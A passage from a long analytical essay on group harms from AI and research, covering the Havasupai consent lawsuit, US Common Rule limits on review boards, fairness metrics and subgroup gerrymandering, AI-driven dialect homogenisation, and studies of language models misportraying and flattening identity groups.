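Arguments about group harm often cite the Havasupai lawsuit against Arizona State University's governing board. According to *Developing Successful Collaborative Research Partnerships with AI/AN Communities* (AI/AN means American Indian and Alaska Native), members of the tribe approached the anthropologist John Martin in 1989 and asked why diabetes was becoming more common among them. Martin brought in the geneticist Therese Markow. From 1990 to 1994, about 400 members gave blood, and all signed a form allowing study of "the causes of behavioral/medical disorders".

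*Indigenous Peoples' human genomic sovereignty* differs in reporting that the researchers sought no written informed consent and spoke only of diabetes, though it quotes the same wording from the form. It puts the numbers at about 100 people in June 1990 and 130 between 1991 and 1994, and adds that in May 1990 the tribal council had authorised research on a genetic link to diabetes. In both accounts, the people who gave blood believed it was for diabetes research.

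The researchers did not find the genetic link they were looking for. They then used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and migration, as *Designing Inclusive HPV Cancer Vaccines and Increasing Uptake among Native Americans* recounts. The university's review board had approved studies of both diabetes and schizophrenia. Carletta Tilousi, a member of the tribe, learned of the other uses at a dissertation presentation in 2003. In *The Ethics of Our Inquiry*, an interview, Hank Greely explains that research into ancestry caused such offence because it pointed to origins in Asia, whereas the Havasupai knew that their ancestors had been created in the canyon where they live.

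The tribe sued in 2004 and settled in April 2010 for money and the return of the DNA samples. No court therefore decided whether the members' consent had been valid, although the bioethicist Ryan Spellecy, quoted in *Growing Ethical Concerns on Group Harm in ‘Data-Centric’ Research* (Kusterbeck, 2025), says the researchers were "successfully sued".

Most of what went wrong was a defect in the consent the researchers obtained. Members said they would have refused research on schizophrenia, because mental illness carried a heavy stigma in the tribe, and a consent form that named the later studies would have let them do so. The researchers also exceeded the council's permission, which covered only diabetes research. The case is not evidence that careful individual consent fails, because nobody carefully sought members' consent to the later studies.

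Changing the facts, as Viljoen does with Adam, shows the limit of consent. If 100 members had read a full description of the migration study and agreed to it, the findings would still have contradicted the origin story of every Havasupai, including those who had refused. Returning the samples could not undo this, because the university could not take back what researchers had learned from the blood.

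Spellecy thinks working with the community might have avoided the dispute, but the project began with a request from members of the tribe and approval from its council. The researchers failed later, when the purpose changed and they did not ask again. A language developer that recorded people for a keyboard and now wants to sell health screening is in the same position.

### What US ethics boards may weigh

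An ethics board could in principle catch a harm that individual consent doesn't cover. In the United States, however, the Common Rule gives boards little room to do so. Federal agencies share this rule for research on people that they conduct or support, so a company spending its own money may not be subject to it at all.

The US Department of Health and Human Services' *Amended Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) sets out the test for approving research in 45 CFR 46.111(a)(2). A board must find that the risks to subjects are reasonable in relation to any benefits to them and to the importance of the knowledge the research may produce. The board should not count "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research" among the risks it is responsible for. The regulation gives effects on public policy as an example.

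Under the clause, the board weighs only risks to subjects, which leaves out the 9,700. It also ignores harm from applying the findings, which leaves out even a contributor whose insurer raises her premium. The test counts useful knowledge in a study's favour without counting harmful uses of that knowledge against it. Carolyn Chapman, who led the 2025 article on group risks, told Kusterbeck that the consent process has the same imbalance. Researchers must tell participants about benefits to them or others, but need only disclose risks to the participants themselves.

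Elsewhere, the regulation does mention outsiders, requiring institutions to have procedures for promptly reporting unanticipated problems that involve risks to "subjects or others". A board could therefore receive a report about an unexpected harm to the neighbours, even though it should have excluded that harm from its earlier review if the harm came from applying the findings.

The exclusion was deliberate. The National Commission, which wrote the Belmont Report, debated intensely whether boards should consider risks that arise from research results, and its recommendations ruled this out. Chapman's explanation is that the regulations assume participants bear the risks of research now and society enjoys the benefits later. That fairly describes an early drug trial. Chapman and colleagues also cite another scholar, Klitzman, who guessed that the drafters did not want social risks to impede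 science.

That worry is reasonable. A board may have as few as five members, and if it could refuse a study because of the likely effect on policy, it could suppress findings that powerful people dislike. A study of lead in a poor district's water might embarrass the city and lower house prices, but the residents would still need the results.

But the assumption about who bears the risks fits AI badly. In the language case, contributors run only a small risk by taking part, and most of the people the model can harm are not contributors. The harm may not be long-range either. A developer applies the knowledge from the research on the day it releases the model, and anyone with access can then begin guessing at people's health.

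Waeiss and colleagues write that only the United States prohibits ethics committees from considering such downstream consequences. In 2021 the federal Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP) held a workshop on whether the research community has a responsibility to protect third parties. A year later, the SACHRP committee recommended limited responsibility for them.

Under HHS's rules, a US study that involves several institutions normally needs approval from only one review board, but a law, including a tribal law, can require more. A tribe can therefore pass a law requiring approval from its own board as well, which speakers of a minority language cannot do if they have no government.

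### The debate over changing the rule

Chapman and colleagues published their article online in November 2023, and it appeared in print in early 2025 with 15 commentaries and an editorial. They asked boards to weigh group harm and researchers to disclose it, and they also questioned the rules for waiving consent. When a board decides whether to waive consent, it considers the risk to subjects, so a study can qualify for a waiver even if it could harm a whole group.

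Extending that test to groups would require defining "minimal risk" for a group, which Chapman and colleagues admit may be hard. The usual standard for individuals compares a study's risks with those of daily life. If applied to groups, it could work against people who already face insults or refusals every day, because the risks of almost any study would seem minor by comparison.

One of their examples is a 2019 genomic study of same-sex sexual behaviour. People who give broad consent to future health research may not expect it to include such a study. Sara Meeder, who directs research protections at a New York hospital and co-wrote one of the commentaries, gave Kusterbeck the parallel example of an AI system that tries to infer sexual orientation from photographs. Such a system could expose people who never supplied a picture. Meeder would want a board to ask where the images came from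 and whether the study's scientific merit justified the risks. She thinks boards should mainly help researchers reduce harm, and that they can consider group harm without rejecting a study.

The commentators disagreed about whether to change the rule. Halmai, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Common Rule Revisions to Govern Machine Learning on Indigenous Data*, supported revision because they thought AI could otherwise circumvent Indigenous peoples' right to govern themselves. Rhodes and Blanchard (2025), in *Research and Reasons*, defended the clause on long-range effects. Meeder and her co-author Megan Doerr raised the problem of deciding which groups to consider, since researchers can create new ones through analysis, such as the algorithmic groups described earlier.

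In the editorial, Waeiss and colleagues share the concern about group harm but reject the proposed solution. They argue that boards are already overburdened and that members often lack training in the rules they apply. There is still no strong evidence that complying with boards protects participants. Researchers who have to name the group at risk may pick a familiar social category that doesn't match the people they are studying. Consent forms already contain too much, and asking participants to judge a study's effects on a whole group moves responsibility away from the researcher.

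They also argue that a participant who learns of a group harm cannot escape it by refusing. The language case supports this, since even 20 well-informed refusals among the people with the condition would leave the estimate just inside its original margin. Disclosure could still help, because a contributor who knows about the risk can warn her neighbours, who may have no other way of finding out. But it would be a mistake to rely on disclosure as the main safeguard.

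A new duty for boards could also turn into more paperwork. Maya Sabatello, a medical researcher at Columbia University, told Kusterbeck about an earlier study in which board members who worried about harm to groups often felt powerless to require changes and tended to ask for additions to the consent form. Sabatello thinks boards should ask what researchers have done to anticipate group harm and whether they have consulted the community substantively. Boards should also consider what a participant could reasonably have expected. Someone who joins a cancer study, for example, may not expect researchers to use her data to study intelligence.

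Waeiss and colleagues would rather make researchers themselves responsible. At Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review, faculty members help applicants think through a project's possible harms. Before the grant money is released, applicants explain how they will reduce those harms. The European Research Council runs a similar process, and for projects with complex ethical issues it writes the applicants' commitments into the grant contract. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has asked authors to discuss the effects of their work on society. The editorial concedes that these processes take a lot of reviewers' time and could be reduced to a checklist.

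It also relies heavily on "the virtuous investigator". The two funding schemes look more promising, because an applicant must address the harm to get the money or comply with the contract. A commercial developer doesn't apply for grants, but a large customer, such as an education ministry that wants the keyboard for its schools, could impose a similar condition.

In *Wanted, but Elusive*, their March 2025 reply to the commentators, Chapman and colleagues explained that their main goal had been to start a discussion about what, if anything, researchers and regulators should do about group harm. This was consistent with their original article, in which they had also called for more debate and evidence before anyone settled on a regulation. But they conceded in the reply's title that clear solutions are still missing.

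### When consent is enough

While that debate continues, a developer can put four questions to each harm on its list.

1. **Does the harm fall only on people who gave consent?** If a leak reveals a contributor's own answers, it mainly does. If an insurer uses the model on callers, it does not.
2. **Did they agree to this use?** A broad phrase on a form is weak evidence if the developer talked only about a keyboard.
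3. **Would refusing have kept the harm away from the person who refused?** The developer can test this by leaving out one contributor's data, training the model again and checking whether its guesses about her change.
4. **Could they refuse without losing something they need?** A speaker who can get the only keyboard in her language by handing over her medical history has little real choice.

Consent is enough when the answer to all four questions is yes. For example, a speaker who is losing her voice to illness might ask the developer to build a synthetic copy of it for her private use. She understands the risks, she bears nearly all of them, and the copy will not exist if she says no.

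When the answer to the second or fourth question is no, the developer can often repair the consent by going back to people with a clear account of the new use and a fair alternative for those who refuse. A better consent form cannot fix a no to the first or third question. In the health complaint, the answers to both of those are no, so the developer has to remove the health data, restrict who can use the model, or seek a decision from the wider group, for example through an assembly of speakers.

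## Testing whether fairness measures cover the harm

A fairness test might catch a harm that consent does not cover. The language developer tested for gaps between women and men and between older and younger speakers and found none, but what that result rules out depends on the formula used in the test.

### What the formulas require

The individual fairness rule of Dwork and colleagues, *D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)*, leaves open how to calculate *D*. One way is to add up the differences between the two people's chances of each outcome and halve the total:

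*D(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(a) − Q(a)|*.

Suppose a lender's model approves one applicant with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.6. Their chances differ by 0.3 for approval and by 0.3 for refusal, so *D* is 0.3. The lender passes only if the two applicants are at least 0.3 apart on the agreed scale of creditworthiness, *d*.

The test is therefore only as good as that scale. Dwork and colleagues imagined that a regulator would impose the scale or a civil rights organisation would propose it. They wanted it to be public and open to revision, and conceded that it would usually be society's best approximation to the truth. Buyl and De Bie (2022), in *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness*, point out that anyone with an unbiased scale of similarity could use it directly to build a fair classifier, so making the scale is as hard as the original problem. According to *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded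 Awareness* (2018), examining a sample cannot guarantee that the rule holds for every pair in a population.

Group measures need no scale of similarity. Write *Ŷ = 1* if the model approves someone, *Y = 1* if she would in fact repay, and *G* for her group. Equal approval rates require

*Pr[Ŷ = 1 | G = a] = Pr[Ŷ = 1 | G = b]*.

Equal error rates require the model to make each kind of mistake equally often in both groups:

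*Pr[Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = a] = Pr[Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = b]* (approving people who would not repay)

This measure requires the model to refuse people whose true outcome is positive (Y = 1) at the same rate in groups a and b:

*Pr[Ŷ = 0 | Y = 1, G = a] = Pr[Ŷ = 0 | Y = 1, G = b]*

A lender can rarely give groups both equal approval rates and equal error rates. Let *b* be the share of a group who would repay, *t* the share of those people whom the model approves, and *f* the share of those who would not repay whom it approves. The group's approval rate is *f + b(t − f)*. If *t* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.1 in two groups, their error rates are equal, but the approval rate is 45 per cent in a group where half would repay and 24 per cent in a group where a fifth would. With equal error rates, these groups could have the same approval rate only if *t* equalled *f*, and the model would then be useless because it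 would approve good and bad borrowers equally often.

Buyl and De Bie describe a real dispute of this kind over COMPAS, an algorithm that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Critics found that it wrongly rated black defendants as high-risk far more often than white ones. Its defenders replied that it was equally calibrated, meaning that black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at similar rates. Both claims were correct, and later proofs showed that a model can't have both equal calibration and equal error rates except in trivial cases.

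### Why the two families conflict less than they seem to

Individual and group measures also appear to conflict. If a college equalises admission rates between two groups, it may turn away an applicant and admit someone from the other group with a lower test score. Binns argues that the underlying disagreement is about why the scores differ.

Suppose the admissions panel concludes that applicants from group A score 100 points lower on average because they face more adversity. It could require equal admission rates (a group measure) or count an applicant from group A with 1500 points as similar to one from group B with 1600 (an individual measure). Both choices treat the gap as an injustice to correct. If the panel instead concludes that the gap reflects free choices, it could compare raw scores (an individual measure) or require equal calibration (a group measure that allows unequal admission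 rates).

Binns adds that individual fairness is also a rule about groups, only smaller ones. Two applicants with the same recorded features get the same result even if they differ in other ways, so each result still depends on past data about people who resembled the applicant.

The argument is convincing about principles, but the choice of measure can still change who is admitted. An applicant from group A whose parents paid for a tutor gets the extra 100 points too. Binns accepts that the measures differ in how organisations apply them, and notes that one may also question whether a decision-maker should have the power to use a model at all, even with the right assumptions. But if both kinds of measure reflect the same concerns, a developer who tests with both gets less extra protection than it might expect, because both can miss a harm that doesn't show up as unequal treatment.

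### Hidden subgroups

A model can give equal results to every group the developer checked and still fail people who belong to two of them. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with two sexes and two racial groups, whose four combinations are equally common. The model approves only men of group A and women of group B.

| Approval rate | Group A | Group B | Both groups |
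|---|---|---|---|
| **Men** | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| **Women** | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| **Both sexes** | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A model can approve 50 per cent of men, of women, of group A and of group B, yet never approve women of group A or men of group B. Comparing only men with women, or group A with group B, does not reveal this. The problem is called "fairness gerrymandering", after the practice of drawing electoral districts that look fair but favour one party.

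The language developer's test could hide the same pattern. Suppose the model gets 5 per cent of words wrong for older women and younger men, and 25 per cent wrong for older men and younger women. If the four groups are equally common, the developer's report will show an average error rate of 15 per cent for women, for men, for older speakers and for younger speakers.

Kearns and colleagues found similar violations in real data after applying standard machine-learning methods. A review, *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), reports later experiments in which common techniques for making models fairer often equalised results for each trait separately but left substantial gaps for combinations of traits.

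Looking at smaller groups can also make a gap disappear. Buyl and De Bie recall that the University of California, Berkeley, accepted 44 per cent of men and 35 per cent of women in autumn 1973. In most of the departments they show, women had the higher acceptance rate. Their overall rate was lower because they applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. A developer who finds more errors for hill speakers than for coastal ones should check whether the hill speakers had worse microphones.

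Individual fairness catches the pattern in the table if the agreed scale ignores sex and race. Two equally creditworthy women, one from each group, would be at distance 0, but the model approves one for certain and refuses the other, so *D* is 1. Kearns and colleagues offer a group measure that needs no such scale. For every subgroup *g*, they require

*Pr[g] × |Pr[Ŷ = 1] − Pr[Ŷ = 1 | g]| ≤ γ*,

where *γ* (gamma) is the tolerance. Each of the four combinations is a quarter of the population and is 50 points away from the overall rate, so the product is 0.125. A tolerance of 0.05 would expose the problem.

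The formula multiplies each gap by the size of the subgroup, so even a large gap can go undetected in a very small group. Suppose the language community includes 40 deaf children, and the model fails for all of them and works for everyone else. The product is about 0.004, so the model passes easily. Kearns and colleagues need this allowance because nobody can reliably estimate rates for tiny groups, but a developer should check such a group separately, whatever the formula gives.

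The amount of data needed depends on how much precision the developer wants for small groups. Ten yes-or-no traits produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 full combinations. Estimating a failure rate to within 5 points either way can take 384 people, so doing it for every combination would take about 393,000 people, or 39 times the number who speak the language. Buyl and De Bie note more generally that the number of subgroups grows exponentially as traits are added, and testers lose the statistical power that made group measures attractive.

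Kearns and colleagues calculate that the data needed for 2ᵈ subgroups grows only in proportion to *d/ε²*, where *d* is now the number of traits and *ε* the permitted error, so doubling the number of traits only doubles the data needed. The two claims are compatible because estimates for small groups can be rough when the measure gives those groups little weight.

Testing many subgroups brings other problems:

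- **False alarms.** At the usual 5 per cent significance level, 1,024 separate tests would flag about 51 combinations even if the model treated everyone alike. Any imperfect model is also "unfair" to the people it happened to get wrong, so Kearns and colleagues consider only groups that a simple rule about protected traits can define.
- **Computation.** They prove that finding the worst-treated subgroup is computationally hard in the worst case. Ordinary learning algorithms nevertheless worked well as a substitute in their experiment, which used 18 protected attributes.
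- **Privacy.** Testers have to know each person's traits. With 10,000 speakers and 1,024 combinations, the average combination has about ten members, and neighbours could easily work out who they are.

The language developer would do better to choose a few combinations from its list of affected groups. Sex, age and region, each split in two, give eight combinations. Estimating the failure rate for each combination to within 10 percentage points would take about 770 people in total, which is hard but possible for a community of this size.

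### Small effects that reach everyone

The teachers' complaint about spelling involves no badly treated subgroup. The following calculation is an illustration, not an estimate. Suppose a writing assistant replaces a dialect form 20 per cent of the time, for every user, and people then write the form only as often as it survived in the previous round. After one round, 80 per cent of the original uses remain. After three rounds about half remain, and after ten the share is

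*0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107*, or about 11 per cent.

Neither family of measures detects this loss, because the assistant replaces the form equally often for everyone.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that nothing draws writers back to the dialect. Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, analyse this mathematically. In their model, each writer moves part of the way from her present style towards a target:

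*new share = (1 − α) × old share + α × target*.

Setting *α* (alpha) to 0.2 and the target to zero reproduces the illustration. If writers also have a preferred style that moves the target to halfway between the assistant's standard form and full use of the dialect, the dialect's share is still 55 per cent after ten rounds and eventually settles at 50 per cent. Local novels, family letters and teachers who insist on regional forms could help sustain that preference.

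In the same analysis, personalised models can preserve differences between writers. Retraining one shared model on its users' writing changes the common standard, but if everyone conforms to it equally, the differences between writers stay as small as before.

Thejaswi and colleagues also explain how people could willingly accept every suggestion and still dislike the result. A writer who conforms gains clarity and apparent fluency. She has no reason to consider how her distinctive style benefited other people, so writers may collectively conform more than is good for them. The paper supports this theory with simulations but has no data from real writers.

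To track such a loss, they average the difference in style over all pairs of writers. The average would fall if coastal and hill writing converged. But if all writers used a form equally often before release and equally rarely afterwards, the average would be zero both times and would not show the decline. A developer therefore also needs to compare later writing with samples from before release.

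### Experiments on AI and writing style

*AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) tested whether AI suggestions change how people write. The researchers recruited 60 people in India and 58 in the United States, all of whom had lived in only one country. Each person wrote four short texts in English: one each about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and an email asking the boss for two weeks' leave. The researchers randomly assigned 65 participants to receive suggestions of up to ten words from OpenAI's GPT-4o as they typed.

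Texts by Indians and Americans were more alike when the writers had AI suggestions. The average similarity between the two countries' texts rose from 0.48 to 0.54, on a scale where 1 means that the numerical representations of two texts' meaning point in the same direction. The AI moved Indians' writing towards Americans' unaided style more than it moved Americans' writing towards Indians' unaided style. A program trained to identify a writer's country was right 90.6 per cent of the time on texts written without AI and 83.5 per cent of the time on texts written with it.

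For the emails alone, the program's accuracy fell from 82.9 to 60 per cent. Guessing "Indian" every time would have scored 55 per cent, since 36 of the 65 people who received suggestions were Indian. The emails mentioned no national dishes or festivals, so the change went beyond subject matter. Corrected grammar does not explain the change either, because errors fell by similar amounts in both countries.

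The content changed too. Indians writing about Diwali without AI described worshipping the goddess Laxmi and lighting earthen lamps, while those writing with AI more often described generic family gatherings and gifts. The first food the model suggested was always pizza or sushi. No Indian writing without AI chose sushi, but it appeared in three texts that Indians wrote with AI. These counts are too small to show that the suggestions changed anyone's preferences.

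An equality test could miss the effect. Texts also became more similar within each country, but the increase did not differ significantly between Indians and Americans (p = 0.30; researchers usually look for a value below 0.05). An auditor who checked only whether AI made one nationality's writing more uniform than the other's would have found no problem. A comparison of service quality would have shown that Indians accepted more suggestions than Americans but gained less speed from each.

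The study was small, and Indians who work on an international recruitment site may know American culture better than most Indians do. The main similarity test also treats thousands of pairs of texts as independent, though they come from only 118 people, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*, ran a larger test and registered their hypotheses in advance. They analysed emails that 86 Japanese and 89 American employees wrote to a supervisor in their own languages. Each employee wrote one email alone, one with a direct AI draft, and one with an indirect AI draft full of apologies and polite requests. The researchers counted markers of indirectness and politeness per 100 words.

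The Japanese used more of these markers when writing unaided. The direct draft shifted their emails by 3.70 markers, compared with 0.23 for the indirect draft. The indirect draft shifted Americans' emails by 4.90 markers, compared with 0.53 for the direct one. Both groups therefore changed their emails much more when the draft didn't match their own culture's style, and Americans were just as susceptible as the Japanese.

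On average, 87 to 95 per cent of the words in the final emails came from the draft. The shifts therefore mostly show that people keep what the AI wrote, and a single session cannot show whether their own style changed. Sakai and colleagues also chose drafts that contrasted as much as possible, and nobody sent the emails.

If a company gave everyone the direct draft, comparing Japanese with American employees would reveal the problem, because one group would shift by 3.70 markers and the other by 0.53. The language developer cannot make such a comparison, because all its users speak the same language.

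Evidence from published writing is less clear. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) trained programs to guess scientists' native languages from their English. The programs' scores fell by 10 to 12 points across three periods, but most of the fall came before large language models, as neural machine translation spread around 2016, and the later drop was not statistically significant. Having a language model rewrite the texts did make native languages harder to detect in every period, but scientific English was already becoming more uniform before these models arrived. No experiment here followed writers for anything like ten rounds.

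### Harms with no decision to compare

Suppose people ask the language model what speakers of the language are like, and 3 per cent of the answers call them backward. Women and men who ask get such answers equally often, so *D* is 0 for every pair of users. Approval rates do not apply because the model makes no approval decisions, and error rates cannot be calculated without an outcome such as repayment. At 100,000 questions a month, the model would still produce 3,000 demeaning answers. These may harm people who never use the model, such as a speaker whose prospective landlord reads one.

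A tester could compare answers by the group they describe instead of by the group the user belongs to. If only 0.5 per cent of answers about the national majority were demeaning, the comparison would show a gap. But the developer could close that gap by letting the model demean the majority in 3 per cent of answers as well. The speakers want fewer demeaning answers, which equal rates do not guarantee.

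*Generative AI and linguistic diversity in academic writing and publishing* (2026) includes a real example of misdescription. One contributor asked a chatbot to rewrite a paragraph in Nigerian English, and it returned Nigerian Pidgin. Nobody lost a loan or a job, and anyone who made the same request might get the same mistake. The contributor noted that people often confuse the two as well, and saw the answer as a step towards visibility. Others may well find it insulting, so a tester needs to ask the people described before counting such answers as harms.

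### How far better measures can absorb these cases

A defender of fairness testing can reply that these examples only show a need for better measures. This is largely right for hidden subgroups, because a developer can test combinations of traits if it can identify people who have them and find enough of those people.

The reply is also partly right about dialect loss. Navneet, Chandra and Zhang (2026), in *When AI Writes, Whose Voice Remains?*, built a measure that compares a text before and after an AI rewrites it, so it needs no second group. They listed 108 markers of Indian, Singaporean and Nigerian English, such as "do the needful", and calculated

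*erasure = (markers before − markers after) / markers before*.

Five small open models removed 53 per cent of the markers when asked to make texts more professional. They removed 72 per cent of the markers of politeness and social position, such as "kindly". An instruction to preserve regional expressions cut average erasure by 29 per cent.

These numbers need caution because the paper also gives an average erasure of about 10 per cent without reconciling it with the 53 per cent, and no speakers of these varieties judged the results. In one model, the preserving instruction also raised the share of cases in which a word survived but lost its social meaning from 8 to 23 per cent. Those cases would pass as successes in a simple count of surviving words. Still, the measure would detect a 20 per cent replacement rate in the first round, when a comparison between groups would show no difference.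 To learn whether the loss accumulates, the developer would have to repeat the measurement on what people write over months.

Researchers can also measure demeaning descriptions, for example by comparing a model's portrayal of a group with what the group's members say about themselves. But this test needs a standard for an acceptable portrayal, and none of the fairness formulas provides one.

Existing measures leave much of this uncovered. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 791 measures of AI ethics from 257 papers. Nearly half concerned fairness, and 104 concerned representational harm. None of those 104 examined the interaction between users and a model's outputs, and none of the measures of wider social harm covered harm to culture. The review also found no case in which anyone had traced a measurement of one component, such as a dataset or model,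 to a harm that users experienced. It covers papers collected up to February 2024, so it omits newer work such as the erasure measure.

Even a good measure may not show what the developer should do. Only 27 per cent of the measures that Rismani and colleagues reviewed came with an explicit criterion for interpreting the result. An erasure rate of 20 per cent may please a family that wants one standard spelling but dismay a family attached to its regional form, and collecting more data cannot settle which family should set the limit.

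For the health complaint, equalising results could increase the harm. Suppose the model guesses a speaker's condition correctly for 70 per cent of men and 60 per cent of women. The developer could close the gap by collecting more recordings of women until the model reaches 70 per cent for them too. The model would then pass the test but expose more women's health. The developer should instead measure how much more accurate than chance the model's guesses are for anybody, and try to reduce that to zero.

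Developers can also measure only the problems they have thought of. Buyl and De Bie quote a technology worker who said that "you'll know if there's fairness issues if someone raises hell online". In the language case, no test before release had examined regional forms, and teachers noticed them vanishing from their pupils' homework. The developer therefore needs a way to receive complaints as well as better tests.

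## Checking how a model portrays a group

Complaints take time to arrive, and the language developer may hope to learn speakers' views faster from the model. Suppose the regional health office can pay for either a second nurse at the clinic or home visits, and asks the developer which one the speakers would prefer. Interviewing 200 of them would take weeks. The developer could instead tell the model to answer as a speaker would, run it 200 times in an afternoon and send the office the totals. Companies already sell simulated respondents, and Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) note in *This human study did not involve human subjects* that some scholars want to use them to study small minorities and other hard-to-reach groups.

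The totals could mislead the office even if every answer sounds sensible. They could reflect what outsiders say about the speakers (misportrayal) or hide how much real speakers disagree (flattening).

### Members, outsiders and models

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson tested for both problems in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (2024). They recruited 3,200 people in the United States through Prolific, a site for finding study participants, and examined 16 identities based on race, gender, race and gender combined, age or disability. For each identity, 100 people with that identity answered as themselves, and 100 people without it answered as they imagined such a person would. In July and August 2023, the researchers also told four language models (GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 2 Chat and Wizard Vicuna Uncensored) to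 "speak from the perspective of" each identity, and collected 100 answers per identity from each model.

One question asked what it is like to be, for example, a woman in American society today. Two others asked about political topics on which the groups tend to differ, such as immigration or healthcare. For race and gender, people also did annotation tasks, in which they rephrased complaints in a positive way or judged whether online messages were toxic.

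To measure misportrayal, the researchers used a program that turns the meaning of each answer into a list of numbers, so that they could calculate how far apart two answers were. For every answer from a model, they found the nearest answer from a member of the group and the nearest from an outsider, and compared the averages:

*misportrayal = average distance to nearest member − average distance to nearest outsider*.

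A positive result means the model sounds more like the outsiders. Five other measures used shared words, distances between all pairs of answers, or ratings of each answer on a five-point scale. The researchers first deleted phrases such as "as a woman" so that the labels could not produce a difference.

Six measures and four models give 24 comparisons for the question about living with an identity. The models' answers were significantly closer to those of outsiders in 23 of them for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. On the two political questions, this happened in 32 of 48 comparisons for non-binary people, 27 for people with impaired vision, 27 for Generation Z and 26 for women, but only 15 for White people. When GPT-4 had to discuss immigration as a person with impaired vision, it mentioned "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at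 the border".

The researchers found no misportrayal on the annotation tasks, where members and outsiders also differed least, so a model had little to get wrong. Wang and colleagues accept that simulation may be permissible for some annotation work, such as labelling a dataset that would cost too much to label by hand. The language developer could more safely use a model to sort abusive messages than to describe life as a speaker of the language.

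All six measures use the same answers and tend to agree, so the counts are less decisive than they look. For many identities, members and outsiders did not differ significantly, so it means little that a model sounded like an outsider. The differences were clearest for Black people and Black women, but these were not among the identities that the models misportrayed most consistently.

The evidence of flattening is stronger. All four models gave less varied answers than real members did on every question, by nearly every measure. In 100 answers, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 usually covered only three of the five points on the rating scale. When the models answered as non-binary people, they often described the difficulty of having their pronouns ignored, whereas one real participant wrote about using both "he" and "they". The rating scale may exaggerate the gap, since people rated their own answers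 and GPT-3.5 rated the models' answers, but measures of the text itself mostly show less variety in the models' answers too.

### Why it happens, and what prompting can fix

Wang and colleagues trace misportrayal to the text that models learn from. Web pages rarely state the author's identity, so a phrase like "a blind person" mostly appears in writing about blind people, which anyone may have written. The problem should be worst for groups that outsiders discuss more than members do. For example, White Americans seldom mention that they are White, but other people do.

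A small language community is probably in this position too. Wang and colleagues make no claim about models trained on text linked to its writers' identities, and the developer does know that speakers made the 300 recordings. But the contributors gave voice samples and health details, and nobody asked them about clinic budgets, so on that subject the model has to rely on what officials, journalists and visitors have written about the community.

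They attribute flattening to cross-entropy, the penalty that training minimises, because it rewards likely answers. This explanation is doubtful. Suppose 70 per cent of the relevant texts favour home visits and 30 per cent favour a nurse, and the model gives home visits probability *q*. Its average penalty is

*−0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q)*.

When 70% of the training examples express one view and 30% express another, a model that gives the majority view probability *q* has an average cross-entropy loss of −0.7 ln *q* − 0.3 ln(1 − *q*). This is about 0.61 at *q* = 0.7 and 1.39 at *q* = 0.99. The loss is lowest when the model reproduces the 70–30 split, so cross-entropy alone should not erase the minority view.

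*SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) offers a better explanation. It compares 13 base models, trained only to predict text, with versions further trained to follow instructions. When people mostly agreed, the extra training improved predictions of their answers by up to 40 points (on a scale where 100 is perfect). The benefit shrank steadily as disagreement grew, and on the most divisive questions the extra training made predictions worse. Training to predict text penalises a model for leaving out any view in the data, whereas later training often rewards it for concentrating on the answer that raters like best. Wang and colleagues included a model without the usual safety training, Wizard Vicuna, and its answers were also flat. But its developers had fine-tuned it on generated answers, so it doesn't show how a base model would behave.

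Better prompts helped a little. Telling a model that it was "Darnell Pierre" instead of "a Black man" usually brought its answers closer to those of Black participants, though not all the way, but this helped less with White identities. A name cannot indicate that someone is blind. To increase variety, the researchers raised the temperature, a setting that makes a model choose less likely words more often. At a temperature of 1.4, GPT-4 used a wider range of words than people did, but only because it wrote nonsense. By the other three measures, its answers were still less varied than people's.

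A developer that only wants a broad range of ideas can leave identity out of the prompt. Random personal details, such as owning a cat named George, usually produced more varied answers than demographic labels did. The labels also encouraged caricature. GPT-4 opened with "Hey girl!" when answering as a Black woman and "Hey buddy" when answering as a White man.

### Tests on newer models

The models from 2023 are long out of date, so their scores are now only of historical interest. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Synthetic Participants in Video-Based Studies* (Shrestha, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested two newer models, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen 3 Omni. 673 American adults each watched two short videos and rated how emotional, dramatic and novel each was. The models received the same videos, along with each viewer's age, gender, income and other details, and had to predict that viewer's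 ratings.

Both models had an agreement score of 0.14 with the people they were simulating, where 1 is perfect agreement. Different people watching the same video had a score of 0.29 with each other, so even a good simulation could not be expected to score near 1. Showing the models three real answers as examples raised their scores to 0.23 and 0.19. Qwen's ratings clustered around the middle of the rating scale, with a standard deviation of 0.82, compared with 1.43 for people's ratings.

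Both models also distorted differences between groups. They predicted higher ratings from younger viewers, although age made no significant difference to real viewers' ratings. They also understated a real difference between women and men. A model can therefore show disagreement where a community has none, as well as understate real disagreement.

Shrestha and colleagues then shuffled the profiles, so each simulated viewer had someone else's details. Gemini's agreement fell from 0.14 to 0.02, but Qwen's fell only to 0.12, so Qwen had barely been using the details. A language developer could copy this test by swapping "coastal" and "hill" in its prompts. If the answers stay the same where real coastal and hill speakers differ, the model isn't simulating either group.

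The SimBench benchmark covers far more ground. Hu and colleagues combined 20 datasets of human answers and asked 45 models to predict what share of a population chose each option. They measured error by total variation distance (TVD), the distance *D* from the individual fairness test, here taken between the predicted and actual shares. In its simplest form, the score is

*S = 100 × (1 − TVD(P, Q) / TVD(P, U))*,

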